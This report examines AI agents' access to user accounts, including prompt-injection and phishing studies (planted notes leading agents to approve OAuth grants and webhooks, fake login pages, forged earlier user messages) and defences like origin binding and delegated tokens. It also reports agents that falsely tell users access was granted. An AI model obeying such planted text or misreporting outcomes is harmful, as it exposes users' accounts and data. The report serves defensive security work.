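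### Hossen's test of planted notes

Brave showed that such an attack could work. In June 2026, Hossen measured how often a related attack succeeded against agents built on the open-source framework browser-use with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agents were already signed in, so the attack involved no login codes. The attacker tried to gain lasting access to the user's account using only a two-sentence note placed on a page the agent would read.

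In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. The note presented an "access review" as an unfinished step and linked to a consent screen where an outside application requested access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in a guide. The guide gave an attacker's web address to register as a webhook, so the service would send the account's billing events there from then on. This user had at least delegated some setup work, but had never chosen where the billing data should go.

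Without a defence, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs. The agents approved the outside application in 53 and registered a webhook in the other 20. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, the agents sent no such requests in 92 runs, so they weren't acting unprompted. The consent screen showed the word "privileged" in the requested permission, and in ten runs it also included an instruction to review the details before approving. The agents approved despite these warnings and tended to report the approval to the user as progress.

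Hossen then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a written rule that text on a page was untrusted and that only the user's original request could authorize an approval. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs of the consent scenario, and one of ten legitimate approvals failed. On another version of the pages, which labelled the parties by role and used the usual OAuth vocabulary, the attack succeeded in only 1 of 10 runs under the same rule. These samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of 35% to 93% for 7 in 10 and 0.3% to 45% for 1 in 10. Still, a company that tests its instructions only on pages that look like an attack could badly overestimate how well they work.

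The 73 successes also depended on a direct, clearly visible note. When the labelled pages used vaguer wording in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the approval in 4 of 10 runs and the older GPT-5.4 in none.

### A check at the service

Hossen proposes adding a check to the service that receives the agent's request, without changing the agent. Before the agent starts, the service gets a list of what the user's task authorizes, which Hossen calls the authority envelope. Each entry names either an application and an account, or a webhook address. The service completes a request only if it matches an entry. A task that asks for a summary authorizes no grants, so its list is empty.

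The agents were just as easily misled with the check in place. They sent the request in all 70 attack runs, 103 times in total because some tried again, and the service rejected every one. A check that rejected everything would also have blocked these attacks, so Hossen ran 73 controls in which the user's task did name the action, and all of them went through.

In a harder control, the user authorized access to one account, but the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and submitted nothing.

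The method works because planted text can change what the agent requests, but it can't change a list the service received earlier. Similarly, a courier that knew the user's task was to move one parcel to Thursday could refuse to change the saved address in the same session.

That courier would have to know that an agent was operating the session, and the agent would have to receive the list through a channel that webpages can't write to. Hossen ran both the service and the agents, so this was easy to arrange. An ordinary shop generally has no such channel to the user's agent.

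Someone also has to turn the user's words into the list. Hossen's software recognized two fixed forms of request and treated everything else as authorizing nothing. "Complete any pending setup tasks" produced an empty list, so the service would have rejected a legitimate webhook address too, and the user would have had to repeat the request with the address in it. Software that interpreted free-form requests would sometimes misinterpret them. The test checked the application and account against the task, but not the extent of the access requested, which a real service would also need to check.

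The check protects only the services that adopt it. In the Comet attack, the code leaked through a Reddit comment, so Perplexity could not have prevented the leak by checking every change to its accounts. A service also cannot easily replace the list by emailing a code to confirm each grant, because an agent with a linked inbox may be able to enter that code itself, as with the spending limit on Circle's wallet.

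A blocked attack can also continue through the user. In 49 of the 53 consent runs that the service blocked, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access review. In two more, it wrongly reported that access had been granted. A user who trusts the answer may press the button, and the approval then does come from the account holder. Hossen therefore recommends that the service tell the user about the rejection directly.

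### Login pages that exist to collect details

In the Comet and Hossen tests, the agents logged in or gave approval on genuine pages. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would log in on fake login pages when the user's task required no login.

The researchers copied 80 real webpages, mostly from travel, shopping, entertainment and information sites and online services. To each page they added a pop-up that presented logging in as necessary to continue and led to a login page they controlled. A language model wrote the pop-up's text to fit the page, without knowing what the user had asked for. The researchers gave the agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information, and a set of invented personal details that the agents could enter in forms.

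Across four models, the agents clicked through to the fake login in an average of 93% of tasks and entered sensitive details in 86%. When the researchers kept the model the same and varied the agent software, the attack's success rate ranged from 68% to 89%. When each page was given nine attempts (three tasks, run three times each), all four models fell for every page at least once.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were especially likely to fill in the form once they had clicked. Guo and colleagues suggest that a stronger tendency to complete tasks makes this worse, because the agent treats the login as one more step. The defences they tried reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them.

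These models are no longer current, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The agents were also given the sensitive details at the start. Many consumer products keep passwords away from the model, but an agent with a linked inbox can fetch an emailed code on demand. A fake courier page could pass the user's email address to the real courier, which would email a genuine code. The agent would find a fresh message from the right sender and might type the code into the wrong page. Guo and colleagues didn't test this attack. The agent would be safe from it only if something compared the page's real web address with the site that sent the code, as a password manager does through origin binding.

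### Emails that simply ask

Some attacks don't need hidden text or a fake page. Varonis, which sells data security software, built an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy to manage a Gmail inbox full of invented business records. Its researchers sent Pinchy phishing emails like those companies use to test their staff. They tested each email with ordinary instructions and with an added section on email safety, which told Pinchy to verify who was writing. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

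| Email | Ordinary instructions | With email safety section |
|---|---|---|
| "Team lead" writes from an outside Gmail account and asks for system passwords | Sent access keys and database passwords | Sent them too |
| "Colleague" asks for this week's customer export | Sent details of 247 customers | Sent them too |
| Offer of a gift card, with a link to a phishing site | Opened the site and entered made-up login details before recognizing it | Blocked at once |
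| Fake timesheet application asks for access to the Google account | Investigated and stopped | Investigated and stopped |

Varonis concludes that agents are already better than many people at spotting suspicious addresses and fake login pages, but worse at noticing when a colleague's request is odd. It calls an attack agent phishing, rather than prompt injection, when the email makes an ordinary request but the sender is an impostor. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find little in such an email.

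Varonis doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the table shows what can happen but not how often. Pinchy refused the fake timesheet application, whereas Hossen's agents gave 53 approvals out of 53. Framing may explain the difference. Pinchy received an unexpected request and looked into where it led, while for Hossen's agents the approval appeared to be a step in their task.

Varonis didn't test login codes, but an agent that emails database passwords to an outside address can't be relied on to keep login codes private. Two of Varonis's proposed fixes would help. One requires a person's approval before the agent first writes to a new address. The other limits what the agent can search when an outsider's email triggered the task, so that a stranger's message couldn't make the agent search the inbox for codes.

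### How often attacks succeed now

Published attack success rates have fallen quickly, at least for some makers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension with improved safeguards. An automated attacker tried and combined many techniques known to work. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

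No successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with that result at 95% confidence. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random, though, since they look for whatever works and reuse it.

Later models have mostly continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that resistance got worse for text that users paste into the conversation themselves.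 Someone who copies a suspicious email into the chat to ask about it may therefore have less protection than someone whose agent finds it in the inbox.

OpenAI also reports a large improvement in resistance to injections from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to compare developers because they test different things. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four settings, including browsers, and for some of them showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score, for known attacks through connectors, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. A score against known attacks is the least informative of these because it doesn't cover attackers who reword an attempt after it fails.

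Hossen's 73 successes in 73 runs and Anthropic's none in 129 can both be accurate. Hossen used a small, older Claude model in an open-source framework, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its own products. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that that model's successor, Haiku 5.5, is much better at ignoring such commands. But Hossen's note also looked like a routine part of the work, and some researchers think attacks of that kind will keep working even as models improve.

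### Can a better model solve the problem?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that it can't, at least not alone. They build on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that the same flow of information can be proper in one context and a violation in another. An attacker can therefore keep the forbidden action unchanged and invent a context that would make it proper.

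Suppose an agent reads an email claiming that the user's partner is waiting at the parcel depot and needs the courier's code, which the user agreed this morning to share. If the claim is true, the agent should probably send the code, but if an attacker made it up, sending the code gives the attacker access to the account. If the real and fake emails look identical and the agent has no way to check, it will send the code with the same probability *p* in both cases. The attack then succeeds with probability *p* and the honest request fails with probability 1 − *p*, so a more cautious model blocks more attacks only by refusing more honest requests.

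The proof shows less than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show such indistinguishable pairs will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify. For example, an agent that can ask the user about this morning can tell the two cases apart.

Even so, their experiments suggest the problem is practical. They set up an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which its user had authorized to read mail but not to send any. Ordinary emails claiming some authority got it to send a message less than 1% of the time. The researchers then let an attacking model revise its emails after failures, with up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts, and it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its most common tactic was to invent an earlier message from the user. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, 63%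 of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Filters also did badly. Two of Meta's injection detectors performed at about chance level in distinguishing emails with a false claim of authority from nearly identical emails without one, because they were given only the email, and whether the claim was false depended on what the user had said elsewhere.

Newer models may well resist these particular emails, but Anthropic's September results give some reason for caution. Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most robust model on the injection benchmark, accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The ability to ignore planted commands therefore seems partly separate from the ability to doubt a plausible story.

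An agent is a different sort of target from a person because an attacker can test emails on the same model as often as they like, then send the one that worked to many inboxes at once. Companies still employ human assistants, who also fall for invented stories, and a low enough error rate might be acceptable for an agent that moves parcels. Agents' error rates are falling.

Users can reduce the risk by telling the agent explicitly which actions need their approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that combined a request the user had authorized with an unauthorized request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of cases, but never did so when the user had stated that outside messages needed their approval. The same statement reduced the rate for the older GPT-5.2 from 65% to 12%.

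Software outside the model can record much of what the agent needs to know before it uses a login code: whether the agent itself started the login, which site sent the code, and which web address the agent is about to type it into. If the site and the address don't match, the software can withhold the code, however convincing the email or webpage was. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend a similar approach, in which the model reasons about context and other software verifies what it can. It is harder to establish from records whether the user wanted the login at all, especially after a request like "sort out the delivery", but the agent can ask.

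## Password managers and automatic code filling compared

Password managers have long checked a page's address against a stored one before filling in a password, and iPhones have picked login codes out of text messages since 2018. Both do some of the same work as an agent that takes a code from the inbox, but with checks that the agent may lack.

### At the login page

A password manager keeps a person's logins in an encrypted store, usually called a vault. Each entry holds a username, a password and the address of the site they belong to. When the user opens a login page, the manager's browser extension looks for entries that match the page's address and suggests any it finds. The user clicks a suggestion to fill in the form. The vault otherwise stays encrypted. 1Password, for example, encrypts it on the user's devices with keys that only the user has.

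The match depends only on the address, not on how convincing the page looks. By default, 1Password matches on the main domain, so it can suggest a login saved for auth.example.com on support.example.com. This helps when a company moves its login page, but it requires trusting the company's other subdomains.

Requiring a click before filling a login protects the user less than one might expect. In an attack called clickjacking, a malicious page tricks people into clicking something they can't see, such as a password manager's suggestion. 1Password acknowledges that an attacker can trigger a fill this way, but because of the address check, the attacker can't get the login without also compromising a page that matches the entry.

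### A lookalike address

GitHub's *Phishing Resistant SMS Autofill* (2020) explains what can happen without an address check. Someone visits not-github.example, which looks just like github.com, and types in their username and password. The fake site immediately submits them to github.com, and GitHub texts a genuine code to the user's phone. The user types the code into the fake page, and the attacker enters it on the real one to log in.

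A password manager interrupts phishing at the password step. It has an entry for github.com but none for not-github.example, so it suggests nothing on the fake site. If it also generates the user's login codes, it doesn't offer those either. The user can still open the vault and paste the password in by hand, and some will, because automatic filling also fails on plenty of genuine sites. But that takes extra effort, and the missing suggestion is a hint that something is wrong.

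Origin binding helps an agent for the same reason. In the LoginTrap tests, agents entered sensitive details on fake login pages in most tasks because they judged the pages by their content. With origin binding, a program compares two addresses instead, so persuasive content on a page can't produce a match.

### Phones that read codes from messages

When a login code arrives by text message, iOS detects it and offers to fill it into the open page or app, which the user accepts with a tap. MacRumors reports that iOS 17 does the same for codes sent by email, with an option to delete each message after use. The Mac also has this feature, and Gadget Hacks reports that macOS Tahoe extended it from Safari to browsers such as Chrome and Firefox. Many people therefore already have software that looks through their mail for login codes.

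With WebOTP, Google's approach, a website requests a code from the browser, which waits for the text message and typically gets the user's consent before passing the code to the site. Google's *Verify phone numbers on the web with the WebOTP API* specifies that the message must arrive on the device that made the request and that the site must send it after the request, so WebOTP can't use codes from older messages. This is much like limiting an agent to codes it has triggered, except that the browser enforces the limit.

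Apple's first version of automatic code filling did little against phishing. When a message had just arrived and seemed to contain a code, the phone offered to fill it in, on the assumption that the user probably wanted it in the box on the screen. It would have offered GitHub's genuine code even on a fake page at not-github.example. GitHub considered this about as risky as typing the code by hand.

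### Codes that name their site

The remedy was to add a line to the message naming the site the code is for. GitHub's texts now end with "@github.com #123456", and a phone or browser that supports the format fills in the code only on GitHub's site. Apple added support in iOS 14, in 2020. According to iMore's *Apple is making SMS-based one-time passcodes more secure*, the phone suggests such a code only if the domain matches the website or an app associated with it. Apple and Google edited the specification together, but senders don't have to use it, and codes sent without the extra line don't get this check.

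For email the position is worse. Wells and O'Connor (2023), in *Origin-Bound One-Time Codes*, proposed putting the code and its site in an email header, a part of the message that mail programs read and people rarely see. Wells and O'Connor, who work at Apple, also set out when software should fill in a code:

- If the page's address matches the one in the message exactly, the software may offer the code.
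- If the page is on another subdomain of the same site, it may offer the code but should show the user which site the code is for.
- If the page belongs to a different site, it should not offer the code.

The proposal also covers a login form embedded in another company's page, such as a payment firm's form inside a shop's checkout. The message then has to name both sites, and both have to match.

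The draft, which expired in June 2024, said that Apple and Google had already built the text message version into their products, but it did not say this about email. A developer who had found the proposal couldn't tell whether Apple followed it, and posted *Missing Documentation for Email Based One-Time Codes* on Apple's forum. The courier's email therefore probably identifies the courier only in ways meant for people, such as the sender's name and the logo, so a phone that fills in emailed codes may be no safer on a lookalike page than a person typing them.

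Wells and O'Connor acknowledge two other limits. Naming the site doesn't stop someone from intercepting the message, and on some platforms the software may need to read every incoming message to find the few that contain codes.

### How an agent in the inbox differs

If a phone may scan all of a person's mail for codes, it is hard to argue that scanning alone makes an agent unacceptable. What the software can do with what it finds matters more. The phone's software looks for a code and offers it, so an email containing the instruction "forward this to the following address" has no effect on it. A language model that reads the same instruction might follow it.

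On a phone, the user also chooses the site. They open the courier's page, wait for a code, and tap it a few seconds later. An agent chooses the page itself, perhaps by following a link in an email, and may be acting on an instruction the user gave hours earlier. A phone user might notice a wrong address, though GitHub notes that people are bad at this. When an agent works alone, a wrong address will go unnoticed unless software checks it.

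When a phone fills in a login code, the website is the only new recipient, but when an agent enters it, the agent's maker usually receives the code too. The agent also keeps acting after the login succeeds, whereas a person using a phone decides what to click next.

Agents could copy the phone's method if more emails named the site the code is for. But a label can't stop a model that receives the digits from typing them anywhere. Comet posted a genuine Perplexity code on Reddit, and a line naming Perplexity's site wouldn't have made that impossible. The address check is reliable only if software other than the model holds the code and fills it in.

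### How 1Password signs Claude in

In a brokered login, a password manager holds the credential and fills it in for the agent. 1Password launched such an integration with Claude on 16 July 2026. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, give the example of a user whose Audible credits are about to expire and who asks Claude to pick an audiobook from their wishlist. When Claude reaches the login page, this is what happens:

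1. Claude sends 1Password a request that names the site and can include a short reason. 1Password treats all of this as an unverified claim and uses it only to look for matching entries and to show the user.
2. The 1Password app on the user's Mac displays the request with a suggested login. The user approves it, picks a different login or refuses, and confirms with a fingerprint or other biometric check.
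3. The app encrypts the login and passes it to 1Password's browser extension on the same Mac. The extension keeps it encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk.
4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login only if the page matches the websites saved with the entry, then submits the form and verifies that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the fields.
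5. Claude starts reading again and learns whether the login worked.

1Password says the secret never passes through its own servers or Anthropic's. Claude can see the title of the approved entry, the username or email address, and the websites saved with it. Before this works, the user has to pair the two apps once, and 1Password checks the Claude app's digital signature to confirm it comes from Anthropic.

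The extension checks the page's address after the user approves the login, so the check still protects a user who approves carelessly. Suppose a planted link takes Claude to a fake courier page and the user approves the login without looking closely. The extension still won't fill in the login details, because the page's address doesn't match the saved entry.

Users can defeat this check by following the advice on 1Password's own help page. If the right login isn't suggested, 1Password advises users to make sure that the saved address matches the sign-in page, and to edit the entry if it doesn't. This is sensible when a courier has moved its login page, but a user who does it on a lookalike page adds the attacker's address to the entry.

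Each approval applies to one agent session, which has its own encryption keys, so a second Claude session can't use the login. (Shane Mac's agents, by contrast, shared their connections.) 1Password describes this as having no standing approvals. Within a session, though, Claude can apparently use an approved login more than once, and the extension may hold it for up to nine hours. This is useful if the courier's site signs Claude out halfway through a job, but users might not expect a single fingerprint to approve access for that long.

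### Which codes the broker can supply

If a site requires a password and a code that 1Password can generate, the user approves one request and 1Password fills in both. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* states that neither the password nor the code enters the model's context.

This protection doesn't cover emailed codes, but users can sometimes avoid them by switching an account to authenticator codes and having 1Password generate them. The agent then has no reason to search the inbox for that site's codes. However, many low-value sites don't offer this choice, and people are most likely to let an agent handle their accounts on those sites.

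1Password for Claude doesn't support passkeys either, and it may not work on sites with a "Sign in with Google" button. The lack of passkey support is odd, since passkeys protect against fake pages better than other login methods do.

A user who declines an agent's login request in 1Password may not realize that the agent might still be able to log in through the linked inbox, using an emailed code or a password reset.

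### Agents whose browser is in the cloud

On 22 October 2026, 1Password extended the idea to other companies' agents under the name 1Password for Agents. McNeal (2026) reported in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* that it would work with Muse and Grok Bot first, with ChatGPT Work, Dot, Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude Duet expected later. An agent identifies itself with a digital key, the user approves the login on their own device, and 1Password fills in the password or code. After a successful sign-in, 1Password clears away what it filled in, which keeps the agent from reading the credential or using it again.

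For Claude on a Mac, the secret never leaves the computer. Muse and Grok Bot use browsers on cloud computers, so a password filled in there has to exist, at least briefly, on a machine outside the user's control. The launch announcement from 1Password (2026) makes the narrower promise that the agent doesn't receive or see the credential, and says of ChatGPT that passwords "aren't exposed to the AI model". This is still far better than pasting a password into a chat, but the user has to trust the company that runs the browser as well as 1Password.

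The user's approval may be weaker too. Each new Claude session requires a new approval, but for the wider range of agents, 1Password says how often it asks "may vary by integration". An agent that runs overnight can't wait for a fingerprint, so makers will want approvals that last. If one approval covers a month of logins, the user no longer decides on each login, and the address check has to provide most of the protection.

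### What remains exposed after the login

A broker's job ends when the site accepts the login. 1Password lists the agent's behaviour inside the account among its "accepted risks" and leaves it to the agent's own safeguards. Travis Media's *Is 1Password for Claude Safe?*, an independent developer's assessment, similarly concludes that the password handover is well designed and that the main question is whether the user trusts the agent once it is signed in.

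The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a group of weaknesses called PleaseFix, which researchers demonstrated in five agentic browsers at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. In Claude in Chrome, a single request to summarize an inbox let an attack copy the user's Gmail, share their Google Drive and take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. Hiding passwords from the model would probably have done little to protect the Gmail and Drive data, because an agent in the user's browser works in accounts that are already open, where the session is, as the Alliance puts it, the credential.

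An agent can also reach the vault itself. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* describes an earlier demonstration by the security company Zenity in which text planted in a calendar invitation led Comet to the user's 1Password account. By default, the 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the user in to 1Password's website, so Comet could open the vault like any other page without anyone approving a request.

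According to Zenity, 1Password confirmed that the root cause was in Comet, Perplexity's browser. Comet did follow the planted instructions, but 1Password's default settings determined how much Comet could reach. 1Password responded with options to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before filling in a password. Users had to find and enable these themselves, which leaves many people unprotected.

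1Password's July 2026 release added Agentic Mode, which hides the browser extension's interface whenever a compatible agent takes control of the browser, so the agent can't use it to reach other logins. Agentic Mode is on by default, even for people who never set up the integration with Claude.

### The password and the code in one vault

One objection to treating password managers as the careful alternative is that many people keep a site's password and its code generator in the same vault. Anyone who gets into the vault then has both steps of the login, just as anyone who gets into a mailbox may have both the reset link and the emailed code. It seems inconsistent to accept this arrangement in a vault but object to it in a mailbox.

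A vault that stores passwords and generates login codes no longer provides two independent login steps. In the Comet demonstration, a second login step on the 1Password account would have prevented a full takeover of that account, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from extracting individual entries. If an entry also contained a code generator, the agent could have obtained both the password and a valid code. Keeping the second step on a separate device is worthwhile for a bank account or for the mailbox that receives password resets for other accounts.

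Even so, the combined vault keeps much of the second step's protection. A thief who gets a password from a data breach still can't compute the code. The combined vault may also be safer than a separate authenticator app against a lookalike site, because the manager won't offer its code to the wrong address, while a person reading the code off a phone may type it into the fake site. Keeping both steps in one vault makes a break-in more damaging but phishing less likely to succeed, which seems a reasonable trade for most ordinary accounts.

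Requiring the user to act is a weaker part of the defence, because one fingerprint can release both the password and the code, and people get used to giving it. But an agent that needs a new approval still can't log in while its user is asleep.

A linked inbox has neither protection unless the agent's maker adds it. A prompt like Dot's requires the user to act, and software could check that the code's sender matches the page. That check would sometimes block a genuine login because some companies send their codes through another firm's domain. The agent would then have to ask the user to check the address.

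## OAuth delegation and separate identities for agents

Checking the site's address keeps a login code from going to the wrong site, but the agent still signs in as the user. An OAuth grant, which most mail connectors use, would give the agent its own access. A courier could offer such a grant for deliveries.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

Suppose the courier did offer it. Linking the account and moving a parcel would go like this:

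1. **Request.** The agent's maker has registered its application with the courier. When the user chooses to link the account, the product sends the user's browser to the courier's own site, along with the application's identifier and the scopes it wants, such as "view deliveries" and "change delivery dates".
2. **Consent screen.** The user signs in there, perhaps with an emailed code, and sees the application's name and the permissions it has requested.
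3. **Token.** If the user agrees, the courier sends the browser back with a short string that works once. The maker's server exchanges the string for an access token.
4. **Use.** The agent attaches the token to each request. The courier checks the scope, so it would accept a new delivery date but refuse a new password.
5. **Expiry.** An access token often lasts about an hour. Many applications also get a refresh token, which fetches new access tokens without the user and explains how a grant can outlive the errand by months.
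6. **Revocation.** The user removes the application from a list in the courier's settings. An access token already issued may work until it expires, but the courier issues no more. The user's password and other linked applications stay as they were.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A newer standard called DPoP ties the token to a key that the application keeps, so a thief can't use the token without the key.

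A grant is also only as trustworthy as the login that precedes it. If the courier accepts emailed codes, an agent with a linked inbox could sign in, open the consent screen and press "Allow" itself. In Hossen's tests, the agents were already signed in, and they approved such screens on instructions from a planted note.

### What happened with bank data

In the 2000s, budgeting services such as Mint needed balances and transactions from their users' banks, but few banks offered an interface for this. Users therefore gave the service, or a data company behind it, their online banking username and password. Its software logged in as the user and copied the figures off the page, which is called screen scraping. When banks added one-time codes, the services asked users for those too.

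A budgeting service only needed to read account data, but the customer's bank password could also open the parts of the account used for payments. Because the service logged in as the customer, the bank had trouble telling it from a thief. A customer who wanted to drop one service had to change the password, which also cut off every other service that used it. A break-in at the data company could expose working bank passwords.

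Large banks moved these companies to interfaces based on OAuth. Under Britain's Open Banking system, which started in 2018, customers approve access at their own bank and the budgeting service never needs the password. The change took years even though banks had strong reasons to make it, including pressure from regulators, and a courier has much weaker reasons to do the same.

### Signing in as the user

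When an agent logs in with an emailed code, the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. South wants to replace it with delegation, in which the agent acts under its own identity with authority the user has given it.

In the parcel example, the courier's log might record that anna@example.com signed in at 02:14 and changed a delivery date. It may also show an unfamiliar device and a data centre's network address, which are clues but don't identify the agent. If the new date is wrong, the courier can't tell from the log whether Anna, her agent or an intruder chose it. Meta's promised audit trail would help a Muse user work out what happened, but the courier doesn't control that record and has little reason to rely on it.

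The login also gives Muse access to the whole account. According to Axios, users can limit Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period. These limits are useful, but only Meta enforces them. If Meta's controls failed, the courier would let Muse do anything Anna could do, because it has accepted a full login.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

South's alternative is an on-behalf-of token, an access token that identifies both the user who gave the authority (in the `sub` field) and the agent using it (in `act` or `azp`). The courier could log both identities, let Anna change her saved address while refusing the same request from her agent, and cut off the agent without signing Anna out.

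With ordinary OAuth, the courier already knows which application is calling. But one application may run many agents for the same person, as Shane Mac's did, and South thinks the application's identifier contains too little information to tell them apart.

Delegation gets harder when one agent hands part of a job to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth was never meant to handle such chains efficiently, because each handover needs another token nested inside the last. South wants every handover to narrow the permission. Some token formats let the holder do this without contacting the issuing service, but then a user who withdraws permission cannot immediately revoke the copies further down the chain. South suggests limiting the damage from a late revocation by capping how many times a credential works, and one use would be enough to move a parcel.

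South also describes Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an existing standard for agents that need permission while the user is away. The agent sends a request to the user's phone and carries on with other work until the user answers. This would avoid the problem of a login code expiring while the agent waits.

The standards behind all this are at different stages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, finished one for exchanging tokens in 2020, and it already has places for both the user and the party acting for them. The work specific to agents consists mostly of Internet-Drafts, which are proposals with no official standing that lapse after six months unless someone renews them. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, lists these as still in progress in November:

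- **AIMS**, from an IETF working group, combines existing standards into a model for how agents log in and get permissions.
- **ID-JAG** lets a company's login system decide which applications an agent may reach. Login providers for businesses have already adopted it, but a personal courier account has no such system behind it.
- **AAuth**, now at revision 11, gives each agent its own signing key and signs every request.

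South's main example in 2025 was another draft, "OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users". Ganesan's review of related standards doesn't mention it, which may mean attention has moved elsewhere. The 2020 standard already covers the basic format, so a courier could start accepting such tokens without waiting for the drafts.

### Permission for one task

Naming the agent doesn't limit what it can do, and scopes limit it only roughly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scope for reading files doesn't specify the purpose of the task, which documents are relevant, who may receive them or how often the agent may read them. The permission also doesn't end when the task does. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a proposal for agent delegation, separates limits on actions from limits on resources. The parcel errand needs both, since the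 agent should change only the date, and only for one parcel.

Sharma and colleagues use a bank transfer to show how an OAuth permission can be broader than the user's request. The user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, but OAuth can give the agent permission to make transfers in general, which lets it pay anyone any amount. A spending cap is only a partial remedy, because a $500 cap would still let the agent pay $499.

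Since 2023, a standard called Rich Authorization Requests has let applications include such details when they ask for permission. Sharma and colleagues object that every call then needs its own approval, which leads back to users approving everything, and that some amounts aren't known in advance. Their objection is fair for long tasks but weaker for the parcel, where one request could name the parcel and the new date at the start.

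The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another approach, which issues tokens with only the scopes that match the meaning of the task. An agent asked when a parcel will arrive would get permission to view deliveries but not to change them. This approach is still restricted to scopes the courier has defined, and couriers are unlikely to define one limited to a specific day, such as Thursday.

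PAuth, the system from Sharma and colleagues, treats the user's task as the permission instead of using scopes. For example, the user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task digitally, so the agent can't alter it. Citi and Chase both receive it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into simple code, and ordinary software turns the code into a rule. Chase now expects a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance exceeds $1,000.
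3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signature that covers the figure and where it came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase verifies the signature, does the division itself and makes the payment.
5. If planted text gets the agent to request $301, or a different recipient, Chase asks the user first.

Hossen's check at the service needed someone to supply a list of authorized actions, whereas here each service derives its own list from the user's words.

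In tests on 100 ordinary tasks in banking, shopping, travel, Slack and office software, 26 of which required at least five calls to other services, PAuth let every task through without extra questions. For all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed a value, substituted another tool or skipped a condition, PAuth prompted the user for approval, so a careless user could still approve a bad call.

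These are excellent results on tasks that suit the method. Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully, which excludes vague requests such as "sort out the delivery". PAuth also can't verify a value that a language model has picked out of a document. A tracking number from a dispatch email would therefore prompt a question, unless the agent first added the number to the task and the user signed the new version. The test software also sent the task text to every connected service, so someone who wrote "move my parcel, I'm in hospital tomorrow" would have disclosed the hospital stay to all of them.

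PAuth checks what an agent does with each tool, but a permitted step can give the agent new access. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes a further check whenever an authorized action returns a resource that grants access nobody has yet reviewed. A mail search that finds a login code seems a good example, because the user approved the search, but the code gives access to another account.

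Payments already have a simple form of single-task permission. Meta lets Muse pay through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe that creates a single-use card number and hides the real one. Shops can accept this number without changing anything, which is probably why it exists when there is mostly no equivalent for logins.

### A key for the agent

An agent can't use its owner's passkey unattended, because every login requires a person to respond. Ganesan proposes giving the agent its own keys. A separate program, the Agent Authenticator, stores them in secure hardware, either a chip in the user's computer or a protected part of a cloud server. The model can request signatures from the program but never receives a key.

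To set up a site, the program creates a key for that site alone and sends the site evidence of how well the hardware protects the key. It then shows the user a draft mandate in plain language. The mandate states which agent may do what, at which sites and until when, and which actions need fresh approval. The user signs it with an ordinary passkey. A mandate for the courier might allow one agent to view deliveries and change delivery dates until the end of March, but require it to ask before changing an address.

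At each login, the site sends a fresh challenge and the program checks the mandate before signing. The software that runs the agent supplies the site's address from the live connection, so the program gets the actual address even if a fake courier page has misled the model. If the action needs approval, the user's phone shows a description of it and the user signs that single action with the passkey. The site then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

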